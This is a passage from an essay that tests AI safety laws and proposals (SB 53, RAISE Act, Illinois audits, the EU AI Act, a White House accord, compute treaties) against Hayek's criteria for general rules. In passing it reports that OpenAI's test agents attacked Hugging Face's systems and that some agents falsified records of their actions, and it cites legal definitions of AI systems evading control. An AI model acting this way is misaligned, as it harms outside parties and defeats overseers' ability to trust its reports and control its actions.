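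In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) defended competition but accepted some regulation. He wrote in chapter 3 that the state can ban certain poisonous substances, require special precautions from people who use them, limit working hours and require sanitary arrangements while preserving competition. But he held that a restriction must affect all potential producers equally, and that officials must not use it to control prices or quantities indirectly. He added that because every such rule raises production costs, its advantages must exceed its costs to society.

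Hayek argued that private property is useful when the owner gains from everything his property does for others and suffers for all the damage it causes. Factory smoke and noise, deforestation and some methods of farming don't meet this condition, because some of their harm falls on people other than the owner and those "willing to submit to the damage for an agreed compensation". In these cases, he wrote, we must find "some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism".

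This is close to premises 2 and 3 of the defenders' argument. The factory's neighbours have not agreed to the smoke in return for payment, and the law cannot effectively charge the owner for it. Ball's developer is in much the same position, because nobody can collect damages beyond what the company is worth.

Hayek accepted rules against risk as well as against daily damage like that from smoke, which matters for AI because a catastrophe may never happen. Precautions with poison are meant to prevent accidents, and in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he also accepted protective measures for high-voltage lines and safety rules for buildings. He would let officials pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading, even though its owner may have done nothing wrong. Rothbard, by contrast, rejected even building codes.

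Hayek argued that the need to regulate smoke, a harm that prices fail to reflect, does not justify suppressing competition where competition works. By the same reasoning, a danger that AI poses to outsiders supports a rule about that danger, but it gives officials no reason to decide which companies should sell chatbots or what they should charge.

### Two arguments against planning

Hayek objected to central planning on grounds of both knowledge and law, and a safety rule can avoid either objection while still being open to the other.

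Hayek (1945) pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much of the knowledge an economy uses is not scientific. A shipper earns his living by knowing which steamers have empty space, and an estate agent by knowing about opportunities that will soon be gone. Nobody can send such knowledge to a central office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things whose differences matter to the person on the spot. Prices let people act on it. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and people all over the world use less tin, though hardly any of them know why.

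The price of tin carries information about demand because people who want tin bid for it. People who want to avoid dying in an AI-aided epidemic have no market to bid in, so the price of an AI model contains almost no information about the danger to them. Hayek's argument is a good reason for officials not to set the price of tin, but it does not imply that market prices already reflect the risk of an epidemic, or that officials can estimate that risk any better than companies can.

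Hayek's objection about law, in chapter 6 of *The Road to Serfdom*, would apply even to a planner who knew everything. He compared general rules to the Highway Code, and planning to ordering people where to go. A driver who knows the code can plan his own journey. But an authority that decides how many pigs farmers should rear, or which coal mines should operate, cannot follow general rules, because those decisions depend on the circumstances of the moment. It has to weigh one group's interests against another's each time, and the people affected can no longer predict what it will do.

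An AI agency could therefore employ excellent virologists and still decide every case at its own discretion, or it could follow clear, published rules that required useless precautions.

*The Freedom of the Prices* (Makovi 2016) describes a dispute over whether *The Road to Serfdom* was aimed only at full central planning. Makovi argues that Hayek's idea of law also counts against command-and-control regulation, which sets the methods firms must use or the limits they must meet. He calls such regulation a "light" form of command socialism.

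Makovi is right that the legal objection covers more than Soviet planning, since Hayek was already complaining in 1944 about British boards with almost unlimited discretion. But Hayek named building regulations and factory laws as compatible with liberal principles, so long as lawmakers intend them to last and do not use them to favour or harm particular people. An order to fit guards on dangerous machines is plainly command and control, and it would pass that test. In 1960 he added that the character of government activity matters more than its volume.

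### Five questions for a rule

Premise 5 of the defenders' argument states that the proposed safety rules are general rules and not central planning. Hayek never wrote a checklist for telling them apart, but his two books supply one:

1. Is the rule announced in advance?
2. Does it apply to everyone in the same position, the state included?
3. Does it forbid a harm without dictating what to make?
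4. Can a person know beforehand whether he complies?
5. Can a court review the decision?

The first question comes from the principle that government may punish people only for breaking a known general rule. A law that punishes anyone who disobeys an official violates this principle, even if the legislature passed it years earlier, because nobody knows in advance what the official will order. Hayek did not object in principle to an agency writing the detailed rules, provided it publishes them first and then follows them. He preferred this to a statute that gives officials vague powers.

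Equality is harder to define. Every law sorts people into classes, and a rule for laboratories that handle anthrax does not have to cover bakeries. Yet a class that sounds general may contain only one company. Hayek admitted that nobody had found a fully satisfactory test. He suggested asking whether people inside and outside the class both accept the distinction, and whether lawmakers can foresee whom the law will help or hurt. A law on frontier AI will do badly on the second question because the developers are few and well known. That cannot be enough to condemn it, or the law could not regulate any dangerous activity with only a few participants. A reasonable test is whether the class is open, so that a newcomer who does the same thing comes under the same duty. The state must also obey the rule. A government laboratory that trained an equally powerful model would have to run the same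 tests on it, and officials could not exempt a favoured company.

The third question excludes controls on prices and quantities. If the state holds a price below the market level, buyers will want more than sellers offer, and someone has to decide who goes without. Hayek thought no general rule could guide that decision. He was more tolerant of rules about how to make things, such as a ban on making matches with phosphorus, whose fumes rotted factory workers' jaws. He thought legislators could not settle such a ban on principle and had to compare its total costs with its gains. Defenders of AI rules don't need to go as far as Hayek did here, since the match workers had a contract with the factory, unlike outsiders harmed by AI.

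The fourth question is whether the law is certain enough. Hayek measured the certainty of law by the disputes that never reach a court because everyone can tell how they would end. He distrusted laws that depend on what is "fair" or "reasonable", which counts against a law that only tells developers to take reasonable care. But courts have applied that standard to accidents for generations, and he accepted that some rules cannot be put into words, as long as people can predict the decisions. A railway's lawyer can look up what judges have expected of other railways, but there are hardly any past cases on frontier AI, so for now the standard gives developers very little guidance.

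The last question is the most demanding. Hayek wanted an independent court to be able to decide whether the law required an agency's particular decision, given facts that both sides can know, and not only whether the agency had the authority to act. He ruled out decisions that rest on special knowledge held by the government. An official who blocks a model because of intelligence they refuse to show the developer therefore fails the test. Officials could still keep dangerous test results from the public, because the developer would normally know what the tests had found.

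Hayek also accepted that the state may occasionally infringe particular rights in the public interest, as when it buys land compulsorily. He confined this to exceptional cases that a rule defines and a court can review, and he wanted the state to compensate in full anyone whose legitimate expectations it disappoints. Having to pay would also discourage officials from using the power when the public gain was doubtful. Hayek could be more generous than Nozick, who would pay nothing to a manufacturer who lost only his most profitable option. A developer would have a weak claim to compensation if it knew the rule before it trained its model, but a much stronger one if it had finished the model before the state created the power to block it.

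The five questions apply only to coercion, so a public institute that tests models that developers submit voluntarily does not have to satisfy them. Taxpayers can still ask whether the institute's work is worth the money.

The questions are also mostly about a rule's form, not its severity. A permanent ban on phosphorus matches would pass all of them, and a general ban on some kind of AI might too. Hayek thought a free economy could adapt to almost any general prohibition. His separate condition that a rule's gains exceed its costs is what protects people from needlessly harsh rules.

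### Licences open to anyone who qualifies

Hayek generally opposed letting the state decide who may do business, but he allowed licensing if everyone who meets the stated conditions has a legally enforceable right to a licence. Officials could not then refuse an applicant because they see no "local need" for another supplier.

A driving licence fits this description, since anyone who passes the test gets one, but a city's cap on the number of taxis does not, because it excludes drivers who are as well qualified as those already working. Mill similarly accepted licences for drink sellers but opposed limiting the number of public houses.

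Hayek was unenthusiastic about licences even in the acceptable form. He thought that laws against fraud would usually be enough, and that it might be better to protect the title of doctor than to forbid everyone else to practise medicine. But he called it "both desirable and unobjectionable" to let only people with certain intellectual and moral qualities sell poisons and firearms. He may have treated these trades differently because patients choose their doctors, while poisons and firearms can harm people who had no part in the sale.

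His view permits an AI licence whose conditions an outsider can check, such as whether a developer has run the listed tests and stored its files securely. A licence that requires models to be "safe" is much more doubtful. Experts disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe, so the official would in effect decide who gets a licence, even if the statute granted a right to one. Defenders of broader licensing could fairly reply that "moral qualities" is also an imprecise condition, though a seller of poisons can at least provide references and a clean criminal record as evidence.

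### What a regulator cannot discover

A rule can pass all five questions and still require the wrong precaution. The economist Israel Kirzner developed Hayek's point about knowledge into an argument against regulation in general. His *Competition, Regulation, and the Market Process* (1982) describes the market as a process for finding mistakes. If one shop sells a tool for $10 while people across town are paying $15, someone will notice and resell the first shop's tools across town for a profit, and the gap will close. Even a selfless regulator who chooses the wrong price or quality has no comparable profit to lead him to his error.

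Kirzner thought that the more serious damage goes unnoticed, unlike a shortage, because a control may block something that nobody has yet imagined. For example, if a law required every developer to use one method of testing, nobody might ever look for a cheaper method that finds more dangers.

Hayek shared this worry. He expected rules about production methods to be wise only in exceptional cases, and he wrote that the loss of new developments "can never be fully taken into account". Legislators should therefore accept such a rule only if its expected benefits exceed its known costs by a comfortable margin.

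Kirzner's argument is less convincing about harm to outsiders. He judges the market by how well it serves its participants' goals, and his examples include milk, wheat, medical care and unsafe toys. Someone who may die in an epidemic is not a participant. The hope of profit leads companies to discover what customers will pay for, and strangers do not pay for safeguards. Companies will still find a few of the precautions that also protect customers, but for the rest, regulation has little discovery to stifle. A law that makes the danger costly to developers could even start such discovery, because each would then profit from finding a cheap way to reduce it.

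Defenders can add that forbidding an outcome takes much less knowledge than directing production. To run a steel industry, officials would have to know who needs steel, what kind, and what else the coal and labour could produce. To limit its smoke, they need to know roughly how much harm smoke does and how to measure it.

The limit also lets firms use knowledge that officials lack. Suppose two factories must cut their smoke by half. The regulator knows of a filter that would do this for $50,000 per factory. One manager knows he could do it with cleaner coal for $10,000, and the other knows he could do it by rebuilding his furnace for $20,000. Ordering both factories to fit filters would cost them $100,000 in total, while a limit on smoke would cost them $30,000 and wouldn't require the regulator to know about the coal or the furnace.

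Hayek also granted in his 1945 essay that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose the right experts. Government scientists may know more than an AI company about which viruses could start an epidemic, but the company's engineers know more about how their own model behaves and how a particular safeguard would affect it. A rule that states the danger and lets developers choose the precautions uses both kinds of knowledge.

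### When the rule has to name the means

Smoke is an easy case because an inspector can measure it every day, whereas no one can measure a catastrophe before it happens. A law against causing epidemics would be easy to write, but it would work only through fear of later punishment, which does little to deter a company that could never pay for the damage.

Hayek remarked, when discussing monopoly, that the law can effectively prohibit only kinds of action, not states of affairs. So to prevent an epidemic, legislators have to regulate what a developer does or fails to do, such as testing a model, guarding its files or checking customers. Someone has to judge whether each measure reduces the danger, which requires knowledge about precautions that officials may not have for a new technology.

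The biological evidence shows how easily regulators could choose badly. A regulator who relied on the models' virology exam scores would have overestimated the danger from novices, while one who relied on the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could have missed the help that trained biologists might get from the models.

Tests also go out of date. If a law had named the simulated network AISI was using in April 2026, officials would have learned very little from that test by December, when the best models were breaking into a much harder network. Hayek wanted permanent rules so that people could plan, but he also said that competition needs a "continuously adjusted" legal framework. Lawmakers can meet both aims for factories by amending a rule every decade or so. An AI rule that named particular tests might need changing every few months, so developers could not plan around it for long.

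Hayek's two objections therefore favor different kinds of law here. If the law lists which tests to run, developers know what they must do, but officials have to know which tests work. If it requires only reasonable precautions, developers can use their own knowledge, but they cannot be sure beforehand that they have complied.

Building codes suggest a compromise. Many list approved materials but let a builder use something else if he can show it is at least as good. An AI law could likewise list measures that count as compliance and accept substitutes that do the same job. This would give cautious developers certainty while leaving inventive ones a reason to look for better safeguards. Someone would still have to judge the substitutes using the same uncertain science, but developers could ask a court to review that judgment.

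A duty to disclose requires officials to know even less. The developer chooses its own tests and publishes its methods and results, apart from findings that would help an attacker, and outsiders can compare them with what other developers do. Kirzner's objection has little force against this rule, because the rule doesn't prevent anyone from trying a new method. Its weakness is that a developer can choose tests it expects to pass.

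Hayek also valued competition between local authorities because it lets people try several methods and see which works best. Such competition suits building codes, since a bad code mostly endangers people in the town that adopted it. It suits frontier AI less well, because if one state requires a useless safety test, the accident it fails to prevent may happen in another state.

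## AI safety proposals tested against Hayek's criteria

Under Hayek's criteria, lawmakers must announce a rule in advance and apply it to everyone, including the state. The rule must forbid a harm without dictating what to make, people must be able to know beforehand whether they comply, and a court must be able to review decisions made under it. Most AI proposals meet some of these criteria and fail others, and how much a proposal restricts developers is a poor predictor of how many it meets.

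### Disclosure and incident reports

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its models' files from theft. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model.

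No official approves the framework or the model. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage the risks. But the state can enforce the promises a developer makes in its framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and must sue to do so, so a court decides every disputed case.

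Holding a company to its own safety document does better on certainty than most of the laws Hayek discussed, because the company should know what the document says. In this respect it resembles enforcing a contract. But it does worse on equality. A company that takes nine of the ten precautions it promised breaks the law, while a rival that promises only three and takes them all does not, so careful lawyers will advise companies to promise less. Even so, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, defends such laws on rather Hayekian grounds, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

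The statute also draws the line nearly where the liberal argument needs it. A single incident must exceed one of the thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill, which are 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an AI system without human oversight, or a system that evades control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, so a developer owes nothing for ruining a competitor by making a better product.

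The duty to report incidents is less clear. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of a model's files counts as one only if someone dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. Under California's definition, OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had used deception to subvert the company's controls in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Some agents did falsify records of what they had done, but lawyers could dispute whether that was enough. The best-known AI incident of 2026 might therefore fall outside the reporting duty. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) treats the way California implements the act as a choice with consequences well beyond the state, and the state could usefully start with this definition.

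New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's wording but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and raises the penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. It also adds a requirement that resembles a licence. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the developer's name, offices, main owners and contacts. If the regulator must accept any complete statement, the requirement amounts to a register of companies and passes Hayek's test for licences. But the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's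 rulemaking power as broad. Hayek would accept that power if the office published its rules in advance and kept to them.

### Computing power and revenue as substitutes for danger

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. President Joe Biden used the same number in a 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked. Its great advantage is that an engineer can estimate the total before training starts. For most language models, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs about

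6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

operations, so the laws cover it. With 30 trillion tokens it would need 9 × 10^25, and they would not.

California's legislators seem to have cared about this kind of certainty. Starting by January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether people can tell if they are covered "before beginning to train or deploy a foundation model". An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly. The final law requires the legislature to adopt any change, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Hayek would have preferred the final version, although a legislature may take years to correct an outdated number.

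The compute threshold does not measure danger, however. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, competed with leading American models of its time, though its training took only roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA, used a similar amount. The state laws would not cover it at any size because they apply only to general-purpose models. Its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, but they did so voluntarily.

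Revenue is an even weaker measure. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with no product to sell, at about $32 billion. A company like that, with no revenue, could train the most powerful model in the world, and California would require little more than incident reports and a short notice about the model's languages and intended uses. The revenue threshold protects small firms from paperwork, which is a reasonable aim, but a small firm's model could help cause just as deadly an epidemic as a large firm's. California's legislators conceded in the act that smaller companies' models might one day pose "significant catastrophic risk".

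A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger better, but the developer would not know whether a model crossed it until after training, and even then experts might disagree. Lawmakers therefore have to give up some accuracy to make the law more certain.

The thresholds also single out a few companies already known to legislators. Any newcomer that passes both thresholds comes under the same duties, but the laws mostly leave out government. New York defines a "person" as nongovernmental and exempts Empire AI, a research consortium that the state helps to fund. A state has little power to regulate federal laboratories, but New York could have bound Empire AI. By mostly leaving out government, all three states fall short of Hayek's standard.

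### Outside audits

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, the act requires large developers to publish a framework like California's and to "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" each year.

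The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied". The developer must publish the report within 30 days, excluding trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

The auditor cannot stop a release or fine anyone. If the report is unfavorable, the Attorney General can sue, and a court decides whether the developer broke the law. The developer has no procedure for disputing the findings before publication, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. That freedom may protect it from an unreasonable auditor, or it may let it shop for a friendly one, as companies sometimes do when choosing financial auditors.

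Predictability is a bigger problem. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has hardly any. Accountants have spent a century developing such standards for company accounts. Until frontier AI has them too, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company. However, private auditors can try different methods and learn from each other's mistakes, which was Kirzner's reason for preferring competition to a single official procedure.

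California has started by setting up a profession of private AI auditors. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, one new law lets the state credential them and another requires them to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire one. If a victim sues, a voluntary audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability. This partly answers Rothbard's complaint that courts excuse builders who followed the building code. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors based inside AI companies, and kill switches.

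Hayek hoped that neighbouring authorities would try different rules, but the three laws differ little except on audits. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks they appear to be intentionally coordinated, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. This uniformity gives developers predictability, but nobody will learn much about whether a different approach would have worked better. The federal government may also end the states' experimentation. A December 2025 executive order seeks a uniform national policy (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

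### Europe's duties on models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its developer must evaluate the model, report serious incidents, protect it against theft, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". These duties began in August 2025, and the act allowed the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026.

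The European act goes much further than a duty to publish, or California's requirement that developers keep their own promises. It requires developers to reduce the risks adequately, and the Commission judges whether they have. The act also defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole". That definition covers an epidemic, but it might also cover a change in public opinion, which a liberal would not want officials to manage.

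A code of practice, published in July 2025, makes the duty more predictable by describing steps that developers can take. A company that rejects the code may show the Commission another adequate way to comply. Many building codes make the same compromise. Meta refused to sign the code, so the alternative matters in practice.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as risky, using published criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of business users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. These provisions make the classification match the danger more closely, but they leave a developer near the threshold less certain how its model will be classified.

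Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in sales could owe up to $600 million for a violation that would cost it $1 million in California. The European Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on its own judgement. For other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, European judges usually defer to officials on complicated technical questions and intervene only when the error is plain. The fines therefore meet Hayek's standard better than withdrawal orders do.

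### Permission before release

In 1959, Coase complained that American broadcasting law let officials award radio licences according to the "public interest", a phrase with no definite meaning. If AI licences were awarded on the same basis, applicants could not know what they had to prove, and courts could check only whether officials had followed their own procedure.

Hayek's criteria would permit a licence that an agency must issue within 30 days to anyone who passes four listed tests and meets a published standard for storing files, provided that government laboratories need one too. Such a licence may well cost more to obtain than a broadcasting licence, but officials could not use it to decide who may compete.

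Few actual proposals fit neatly into either class. Senator Warner's 45-day review by an AI Safety Board could fit either. If the board had to publish its technical standards well in advance and could only check models against them, the review would be a waiting period with an inspection. If the board could write a new standard after seeing a model it disliked, it would have the discretion Coase complained about. Cruz's wish for independent judges is sound in both cases, but judges can do little unless the standard is definite enough for them to apply.

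The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The bill did not create a licence, because no official would have approved models in advance, but developers would have had to guess what a court might later call unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final act has no such ban and relies on disclosure instead.

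Anthropic's draft, by contrast, leaves the decision to block a model to a federal judge. Developers could not predict every ruling, especially in the first few cases. But courts have long experience with orders to stop imminent harm, and the proposal, unlike a licence, puts the burden of proof on the government instead of the developer. A critic who opposes all power to block models may still object to this draft much less than to the European one.

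### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

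*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The accord seems to be the most liberal instrument, since nobody has to obey it. Hayek's criteria apply only to coercion, so a promise does not need to meet them if a company is truly free to refuse or abandon it.

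But these companies depend on the government for contracts, permits and other things. In August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. No statute had set that price, and no other exporter had to pay it. If a president used similar favours to enforce the accord, that would be coercion without any rule. The accord binds six signatories, whereas a law would bind everyone in the same position. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single testing method, so a company cannot know whether it has done enough. The accord also creates no legal duty for a court to interpret. Enforced this way, it would fail on equality, certainty and judicial review, although its duties are lighter than those in Illinois.

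The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Adam Smith warned in 1776 that people in the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in a conspiracy against the public. The companies might discuss only how to isolate test machines, but they could also agree on a standard that suits six large companies and is expensive for a seventh company, and no legislature would have voted on it.

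### Treaties that cap computing power or forbid superintelligence

Proposals at the other extreme would stop frontier development worldwide. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest forbidding anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute followed the book with a draft agreement, which no government has adopted. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

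The ban would have covered DeepSeek's V3. The register would apply much more widely, because 16 such chips cost roughly half a million dollars, which many universities and small companies can afford. Those 16 chips alone would take about five years to reach the banned level.

Yet the cap does well on several of Hayek's criteria. Governments would announce it in advance, and developers could calculate whether they complied. It would bind everyone in the countries that joined, including their governments, which the American state laws do not. It would not require anyone to make a particular product. Hayek's objection to controls on quantity does not clearly apply, because the cap would limit the size of a dangerous activity without rationing a product among sellers. A very restrictive law can therefore be a general rule. Still, the cap would give up so much that only a large risk could justify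 it.

Other parts of the plan do worse. A researcher who gets translation software to run on a cheaper chip may also have made AI training more efficient, and could not easily tell whether publishing the method was a crime. A technical body could lower the limits as methods improved, so a laboratory might lose the right to use equipment it had already bought. A treaty is mainly a contract between governments, so a company that inspectors shut down by mistake might have no independent court to turn to. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a strike would rest on secret intelligence, which Hayek ruled out as a basis for coercing people under law, although he was writing about a state and its own citizens.

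A ban on superintelligence alone sounds more moderate, but it is harder to obey because nobody can calculate beforehand whether the next training run will produce a superintelligent system. A public statement of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support. It does not specify who would judge the consensus. Senator Sanders's proposed ban is permanent, so it needs no such judge, but developers still could not know beforehand whether a training run would break it. A legislator would probably need to add a measurable limit, such as a cap on computing power, to make either version predictable, and that would forbid much more than superintelligence.

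### A single project

Some proposals would let one institution continue developing advanced AI and stop everyone else. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". A national version would put frontier development in a state laboratory or nationalise the existing companies. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal only asked the Department of Energy for options for managing superintelligence, which could include nationalisation.

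This is central planning in the ordinary sense. The institution would decide which systems to build and who could use them, and newcomers could not earn the right to compete by meeting published conditions. The proposal fails Hayek's equality criterion because the institution may do what everyone else may not. A worldwide halt would destroy more economic value in the short run, but it is closer in form to a general rule because it would stop governments too.

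Public AI research does not violate Hayek's criteria unless the government claims a monopoly. A government can fund its own AI laboratory with taxes, as long as it lets private laboratories operate under the same safety rules.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Many critics would regulate what people do with AI instead of setting thresholds. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Lawmakers regulate the bomb, not the motor. When Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he made the related objection that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a dangerous setting.

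Hayek's work strongly supports regulating harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves. A law against breaking into computers applies to everyone, whatever tools they use, and forbids a harm directly. Regulating uses also lets a hospital judge what its model is good for, which a regulator of models cannot know. This is probably the better approach for most harms from AI, such as fraud or a faulty diagnosis.

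It fits catastrophic misuse less well. Starting an epidemic is already illegal, and a terrorist who is willing to break that law will ignore another one. There are also some precautions that only the developer can take. Once a company has published a model's files, nobody can enforce rules about how every copy is used.

Some harms also occur before a product has customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a law limited to products on sale would not have covered the attack. Defenders of use-based rules have a good reply: running an agent is itself a use. A law could require anyone who runs an AI agent capable of attacking computers to isolate it from other people's systems. That rule would need no threshold of computing power or revenue, and it would apply equally to OpenAI, a government laboratory and a student. It might have prevented several of the incidents of 2026,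 and it meets Hayek's criterion of equality better than any of the state laws.

An isolation rule would still leave gaps. A thief can steal a model before anyone uses it, which is why California's definition of catastrophic risk covers "development, storage, use, or deployment". A developer may also not know whether an agent can carry out an attack until after testing it, so the rule would have to cover agents of unknown ability. A legislature can therefore combine regulation of uses with regulation of models, by putting containment in a rule about conduct and keeping rules about models for testing, disclosure and the protection of files.

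A rule about using AI to screen job applicants applies to every employer that does so, while SB 53 puts its main duties on a few very large companies. Critics who mainly worry about the state supervising ordinary business may therefore have more to fear from broad rules on how AI is used than from SB 53.

### How the instruments compare

The table covers the form of each instrument and not its severity.

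| Instrument and status in December 2026 | Announced in advance? | Equal? | Forbids harm without directing production? | Knowable beforehand? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in California (in force) and New York (from January 2027) | Yes | Partly; government laboratories mostly exempt | Yes | Mostly; incident definition unclear | Yes |
| Illinois audits (from 2028) | Yes | Partly, for the same reason | Yes | Partly; audit standards immature | Yes, before any penalty |
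| EU duties on systemic risk (in force) | Mostly | Partly; military uses exempt | Partly; "systemic risk" is very broad | Partly; the code helps | Fully for fines, less for technical decisions |
| Licence with listed conditions (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes, if the state needs one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence at officials' discretion (hypothetical) | No | No | No | No | Only weakly |
| Blocking power in Anthropic's draft (not law) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Yes, before the block |
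| White House accord, if enforced through favours (signed, voluntary) | No | No; six signatories | Yes | No | No |
| Treaty cap on computing power (proposal) | Yes, but limits may fall | Yes, among members | Yes | Yes for the cap, no for the research ban | Doubtful |
| Ban on superintelligence alone (proposal) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the law |
| State monopoly or single project (proposal) | Yes, for those excluded | No | No | Yes, for those excluded | Doubtful |

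## Whether the critics misread the proposals

Whether the critics have misread the proposals depends on which proposal each had in mind. The charge of central planning, for example, fits a state monopoly on frontier development but not a duty to publish test results. Some critics named a specific proposal and described it fairly, while others attacked caution in general.

### Andreessen's list of enemies

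The broadest attack is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He believes that Hayek's knowledge problem overwhelms any centralized economic system, because the people closest to the buyer have the information and the centre "knows nothing". Hayek's argument was about who should decide what an economy produces, and it has no bearing on whether a developer should find out if its model can help someone make a virus. Andreessen also argues that sellers must change or leave the market when customers stay away. But most of the people an epidemic would kill are not the developer's customers, so they cannot put this pressure on it.

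Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the manifesto's list of enemies, which includes "existential risk", "trust and safety", "risk management" and the precautionary principle. Private firms such as banks and airlines also manage risk, so Andreessen is objecting to caution by anyone, not just to economic planning by the state.

Andreessen's better argument, which does not depend on Hayek, is that AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, so slowing it will cause deaths, which he calls a form of murder. But deaths caused by releasing AI count too, so judging a delay requires estimates of both, and Andreessen gives neither. The estimates would be very different for a few weeks of testing than for a ten-year pause.

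Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* applies the title of Hayek's last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), to people trying "to regulate—or over-regulate" AI. The conceit is the socialist's belief that he can shape the world as he wishes. Someone who over-regulates may hold this belief, but a law against letting test agents loose on other people's computers does not shape the world in any particular way. The essay accepts a light-touch regime and expects existing criminal law to deal with most abuses.

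### The Daily Economy on nationalization

In December 2025, newspapers reported that Trump would sign an order replacing state AI laws with a single federal standard. The essay in The Daily Economy called this a step toward nationalizing "the evolution of intelligence itself", but according to the Hoover Institution, the order mainly sought to stop states from regulating AI. The essay proposed a similar remedy, in which Congress would block state restrictions without giving federal agencies new powers. Its comparison to American broadcasting was stronger, since federal licensing left three networks dominant for decades.

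Its economic case draws on Hayek and the historian Robert Higgs. Higgs argued that private investment stayed low in the late 1930s, even as the Depression eased, because business owners no longer trusted that the rules about their property, contracts and earnings would last. He called this "regime uncertainty". The essay warns that AI developers face the same uncertainty from licensing schemes, European rules and a growing number of state laws.

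Higgs's argument counts only against unpredictable rules. A developer can plan around a known duty to publish a safety framework and report accidents, but not around an official who may withdraw its product without warning. A clear statute could even encourage investment if it replaced that kind of discretion.

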